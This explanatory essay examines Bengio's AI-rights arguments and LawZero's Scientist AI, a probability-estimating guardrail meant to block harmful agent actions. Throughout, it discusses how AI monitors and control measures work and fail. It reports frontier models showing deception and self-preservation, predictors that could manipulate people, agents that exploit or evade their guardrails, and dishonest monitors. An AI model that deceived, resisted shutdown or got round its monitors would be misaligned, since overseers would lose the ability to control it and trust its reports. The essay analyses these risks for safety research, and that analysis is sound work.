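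Bengio's comparison with aliens does not settle the matter either. He asked the Guardian's readers to imagine that an alien species arrives on Earth, that we realise it has "nefarious intentions" towards us, and that we must choose between granting it citizenship and defending our lives. The answer is easy when the aliens are known to be hostile, but nobody knows what future AI systems will do. The experiments do not establish that AI systems have hostile intentions, and Bengio's own account of the causes does not require any. The choice is also too narrow, because armies defend their countries against enemy soldiers and still owe rights to the ones they capture. The comparison does show that a conscious AI system could still be dangerous.

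NDTV cites a poll by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that researches moral concern for animals and AI, in which nearly 40% of American adults supported rights for sentient AI. That result covers only AI that can feel, so it doesn't show support for rights for AI in general. If a machine could suffer, being made of silicon would not be a good reason to ignore its suffering. Someone can believe this and agree with Bengio that a chatbot's charm is not evidence that it suffers.

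Anthropic has already introduced a limited protection for its models. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, which took effect on 12 November, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban applies only in extreme cases, and Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The rule restricts how people treat the models but does not give the models a right to keep running.

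Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. Bengio's objection instead concerns what the law would stop people from doing. Suleyman's objection is plausible if models imitate what they read. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model, only one of them on material saying that its welfare matters, and comparing how they respond to shutdown. His objection is a stronger argument against telling models that they matter than against stopping users from abusing them.

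To avoid the dilemma, Bengio and Elmoznino recommend building AI systems that seem and function more like tools and less like conscious agents. The essay that criticises their argument about survival strongly supports this recommendation, since systems that act less like agents would probably be less dangerous and less likely to have interests that people could harm. But companies are already selling agents, and any alternative will have to be useful enough to compete with them.

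## What is LawZero building, and could it work?

LawZero is building Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. It would first act as a guardrail, a separate check that can block an AI agent's proposed action. By late 2026 LawZero had a detailed design, a mathematical argument for its safety and a promise of substantial government money. The argument depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested properly, and the strongest version of the system would cost far more to train than LawZero can afford.

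### The launch

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal on 3 June 2025. LawZero (2025) said it had more than 15 researchers and had started inside Mila, which would remain its operating partner. It said it was founded in response to evidence of deception and self-preservation in frontier models. Fortune's report, *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors* (Nolan, 2025), led with a warning about the same behaviors. The Guardian also covered the launch, but the details here come from LawZero and other outlets.

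The early donors included Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) and the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. LawZero's announcement gave no funding total, but The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* puts it at US$30 million. Bengio chose a nonprofit structure to protect the work from market and government pressure. Starting another company would have conflicted with his view that competition makes companies cut corners.

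### How Scientist AI would work

When someone asks one of today's language models whether a drug works, it produces the kind of thing a person might say. Bengio wants a system that tries to determine whether the drug works, using what people say about it as evidence. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares this system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a system with two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a second part that uses them to answer questions. In LawZero's later papers, an "explainer" proposes explanations and a "predictor" estimates how probable they are. The procedure goes roughly like this:

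1. Software turns each text into a record of who said what, and when. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs count as plain facts.
2. The explainer proposes reasons why the records look as they do. Perhaps the Earth is flat, or perhaps the website belongs to a group with a false belief. For every claim, the system has to consider whether the claim itself is true.
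3. The predictor weighs the explanations. Simpler ones start with an advantage, and each gains or loses probability according to how well it accounts for all the records. A million more flat-Earth posts would hardly help the flat-Earth theory, because it conflicts with everything else in the data, while a community of believers explains the posts perfectly well.
4. The predictor answers a question with a probability, either directly or by averaging over the explanations.

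Statisticians call the ideal answer a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from the starting assumptions and the evidence. A real network could only approximate it, because calculating it exactly would take far too much computation.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say in *The Scientist AI* that an agent needs intelligence, goals and a range of available actions. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and restrict the actions. Bengio wants to use the system as a guardrail, and he also hopes scientists will use it to generate hypotheses and AI researchers will use it to build more capable systems safely.

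### A guardrail in numbers

Suppose an office uses an AI agent to tidy its computer files, and the agent proposes to delete a folder. (This example and its numbers are invented.) The predictor thinks there is a 95% chance that the folder contains only duplicates, in which case deleting it would harm nobody. There is a 5% chance that it contains customer records, and losing those would do harm 80% of the time, because somebody might have a backup. The overall probability of harm is:

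0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4%

The guardrail lets the agent delete the folder if the office sets the threshold at 10%, but blocks the deletion if the threshold is 2%.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions in a month. The predictor gives 800 of them a 0.5% chance of harm, 150 a 4% chance and 50 a 40% chance. If its estimates are accurate, about 4 actions in the first group, 6 in the second and 20 in the third would be harmful, or 30 in total.

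| Threshold | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 2% | 26 | 174 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 970 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 2% stops six more harmful actions, but also 144 more harmless ones. That is not worthwhile if the harm is an hour spent restoring a file, but it probably is if the harm is the publication of patients' medical records. At 0.1%, the guardrail stops every action, harmful or harmless. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in April 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, Bengio said that society should choose the threshold and that it should depend on the kind of harm.

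In LawZero's slightly different formal version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing, so it would not block an action because of harm that was going to happen anyway. This works when doing nothing is safe, as it usually is with a folder. It works less well for a self-driving car with a child in the road, and the paper says such cases need separate analysis.

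The paper also warns that individually acceptable risks can add up. In the invented office, 800 actions with a 0.5% risk each would all pass a 2% threshold. If the risks are independent, there is about a 98% chance that at least one does harm. An operator would therefore need a limit on total risk as well as on the risk of each action.

### Could the predictor develop goals?

Researchers have worried for years that even a machine that only answers questions could become dangerous. If its developers reward it for predictions that come true, it has an incentive to make the future easier to predict. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours an extreme example, in which the machine lies to people until they kill one another, because a world without people is easier to predict.

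LawZero's approach is never to reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. The predictor would train on a fixed collection of past data and be scored only on how well it explains that data. LawZero calls this "consequence invariance". It needs special care when a prediction can make itself true, as when a trusted forecast sways an election. The trainers would then ask what would happen if the system announced each of several answers, without rewarding it for choosing one that comes true. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

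This removes an obvious reason for the predictor to manipulate people, but training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that this is extremely unlikely, because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together. Its example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical messages each, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If 1% of otherwise similar predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000.

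The authors offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. It says:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If randomly initialised networks are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within any group.

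The proof takes a few lines, but it is hard to know how large *R* and *C* are. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion. With the same *R* and a *C* of 100 billion, the limit would be 10%, which is too high to be reassuring. The paper argues that both numbers should be small but says that nobody can directly compute either in practice.

The assumption that the network's mistakes are independent deserves the most suspicion. A network that learned one bad general rule, such as ignoring harm that builds up slowly, could make thousands of matching mistakes without any plan to do so. LawZero's design partly addresses this by making safety questions a meaningful share of the training, so that such a rule would lower the network's score. Experiments would have to show whether it would lower the score enough. The paper suggests training many predictors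 and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

The predictor might also contain knowledge that its answers leave out. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". According to a summary of a talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Its explanations would be in ordinary language, which people could inspect and the predictor could check step by step. LawZero concedes that the network could still have beliefs that it cannot express in words.

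### Can people trust its probabilities in new situations?

LawZero calls a predictor "honest" if it gives its best estimate from the data, regardless of what people might do with the answer. That estimate can still be wrong. If the data contain nothing about a new kind of cyberattack, for example, an honest predictor may greatly underestimate the danger. The safety theorem does not cover such mistakes, although they are one of the most likely ways for a guardrail to fail.

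LawZero replies that the system should detect when it is uncertain. Bengio wants to train it to estimate how reliable its answers are and to refuse when that estimate is low. If an instruction about "harm" has several reasonable meanings, the predictor should account for all of them, which would usually lower its confidence that an action is safe. This should help when the system can detect its uncertainty, but it will not always help when a situation only looks familiar. LawZero's own paper compares such situations to experiments that overturn a well-established scientific theory.

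Questions about people and society pose a further difficulty, because the training data would contain plenty of verified mathematics but few verified facts about what people want or why they do things. LawZero expects the system to carry over what it learns to these questions, because the same words appear in claims and in facts, but describes this as an assumption that needs testing.

The probabilities should at least agree with one another. In the office example, the predictor's estimates imply a 4% risk. If it gave 1% when asked directly, a guardrail with a 2% threshold would block or allow the same deletion depending on how someone asked. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that LawZero's training objective penalises such inconsistency.

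Ordinary language models may be closer to this than expected. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that they broke the rules of probability when they answered without reasoning first, but that reasoning mostly corrected this. With reasoning, they stayed consistent over ten pieces of evidence. This makes Scientist AI look more feasible, but it also means that consistency alone will not distinguish it from ordinary models. A dishonest system can also be consistent, so LawZero still has to show that its training makes a system more honest.

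### Can a guardrail keep up with AI agents?

An agent that is much more capable than its guardrail may find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. The danger grows if the agent learns from the guardrail's rejections. Bengio does not dispute this, and told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest is "hopeless" because no neural network is perfect and a determined opponent will eventually find its mistakes.

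Bengio replies that a guardrail only has to predict harm, so it may need less computing power than the agent, and that it can reject proposals when it is unsure. In the longer term, he wants to build the agent and the guardrail from the same network and train them together, so that the agent never learns to exploit the cases where the guardrail is uncertain.

The second reply is better, but it applies only to agents that developers build in LawZero's way. LawZero plans first to use its system as a guardrail around an existing company's agent, and that guardrail would still face the original problem. It would also have to monitor every action the agent takes, which is hard to ensure when agents get around the controls meant to contain them, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026.

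A guardrail could still improve on what companies use now. Bengio says that small monitoring models are too easy to outwit, while large language models are capable enough but may be dishonest, like a corrupt prison guard. Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. A system trained very differently would be less likely to share the agent's faults, even if it were less capable. But Bengio agreed that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost.

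LawZero first presented Scientist AI as an alternative to agents, so its plan to build agents is a significant change of emphasis. Bengio now says he could have explained the longer-term plan better. In principle, turning the predictor into an agent only requires asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal without causing harm, and then taking that action. This makes the system more useful to companies, which want agents, but it also makes misuse easier, since someone could leave out the condition about harm. Bengio and colleagues recognised this danger in their 2025 paper and said that preventing it would take security measures and laws as well as technical guardrails. The 2026 theorem covers neither misuse nor the safety of agents built on the predictor.

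### Progress by late 2026

In August 2025 LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for safety benchmarks and algorithms. It did not disclose the amount, but The Logic reported that LawZero had raised more than US$35 million. In January 2026 LawZero appointed a board chaired by Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, with the historian Yuval Noah Harari among its members.

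That month Bengio told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier because he had no idea how to solve the problem. He was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, though he admitted that few others who worry about catastrophic risks agreed. In April he told 80,000 Hours that he was optimistic mainly because of about eight months of mathematical work. He thought a small group using AI to seize power had become a more likely disaster than loss of control, because he could now see a way to avoid losing control.

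Mathematics can justify more confidence that a solution exists, but it offers little evidence about whether companies will adopt one. This is probably why Bengio could be so hopeful about Scientist AI and still tell AFP in September that humanity was losing control of AI.

LawZero published the mathematics in July 2026. The paper proves the theorem, which holds if its assumptions do, but reports no experiments with a trained Scientist AI. It specifies what the data-labelling software must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments that would test the assumptions. Fornasiere and colleagues write that work on the system is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales, but that "much remains to be done".

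More computing power should help. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components. On 16 September, the date of the Guardian's interview with Bengio about regulation, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) omits the words "up to", but the final sum could be smaller. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and to build computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

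In February, Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named LawZero's research as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the September funding as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". LawZero, a nonprofit, wanted protection from government pressure but now depends on the two governments for most of its promised money. There is no sign that either has interfered with its research.

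### Will it arrive in time?

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could move quickly because it can use the same kinds of neural network as existing AI companies, and mostly the same raw data. It would mainly change how the data are labelled and what the training rewards. He expected the next year or two to involve a lot of engineering. LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion adjustable connections, from scratch and give larger existing models extra training with its method. It would then measure whether they became more honest without becoming less capable.

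Bengio hopes that companies or governments will pay for a full-sized version if these experiments succeed. LawZero cannot afford one, since even hundreds of millions of dollars is what he called "peanuts" compared with what the leading companies have. Meanwhile, he wants each stage to produce something useful, beginning with a rough guardrail that companies could add to their existing monitors.

The version LawZero could deliver soonest, made by giving an existing model extra training, would not have the mathematical guarantee, because the guarantee requires training from scratch. This guardrail might work well, but people would have to judge it by its test results, as they judge every other safety method. The version with the guarantee has to wait until someone with the budget to train a frontier model decides to build it.

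Wiblin raised with Bengio an argument that many safety researchers make for working on existing models instead. If current practices carry a 50% risk of disaster and fixing the worst of them would reduce it to 10%, those fixes would lower the risk four times as much as a perfect method that removes the last 10%. Bengio replied that people should do both, since developing Scientist AI would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. That is a good reason to fund LawZero, even for someone who thinks it will probably be too late, but a much weaker reason for companies to keep building more capable agents in the hope that Scientist AI will be ready to control them.
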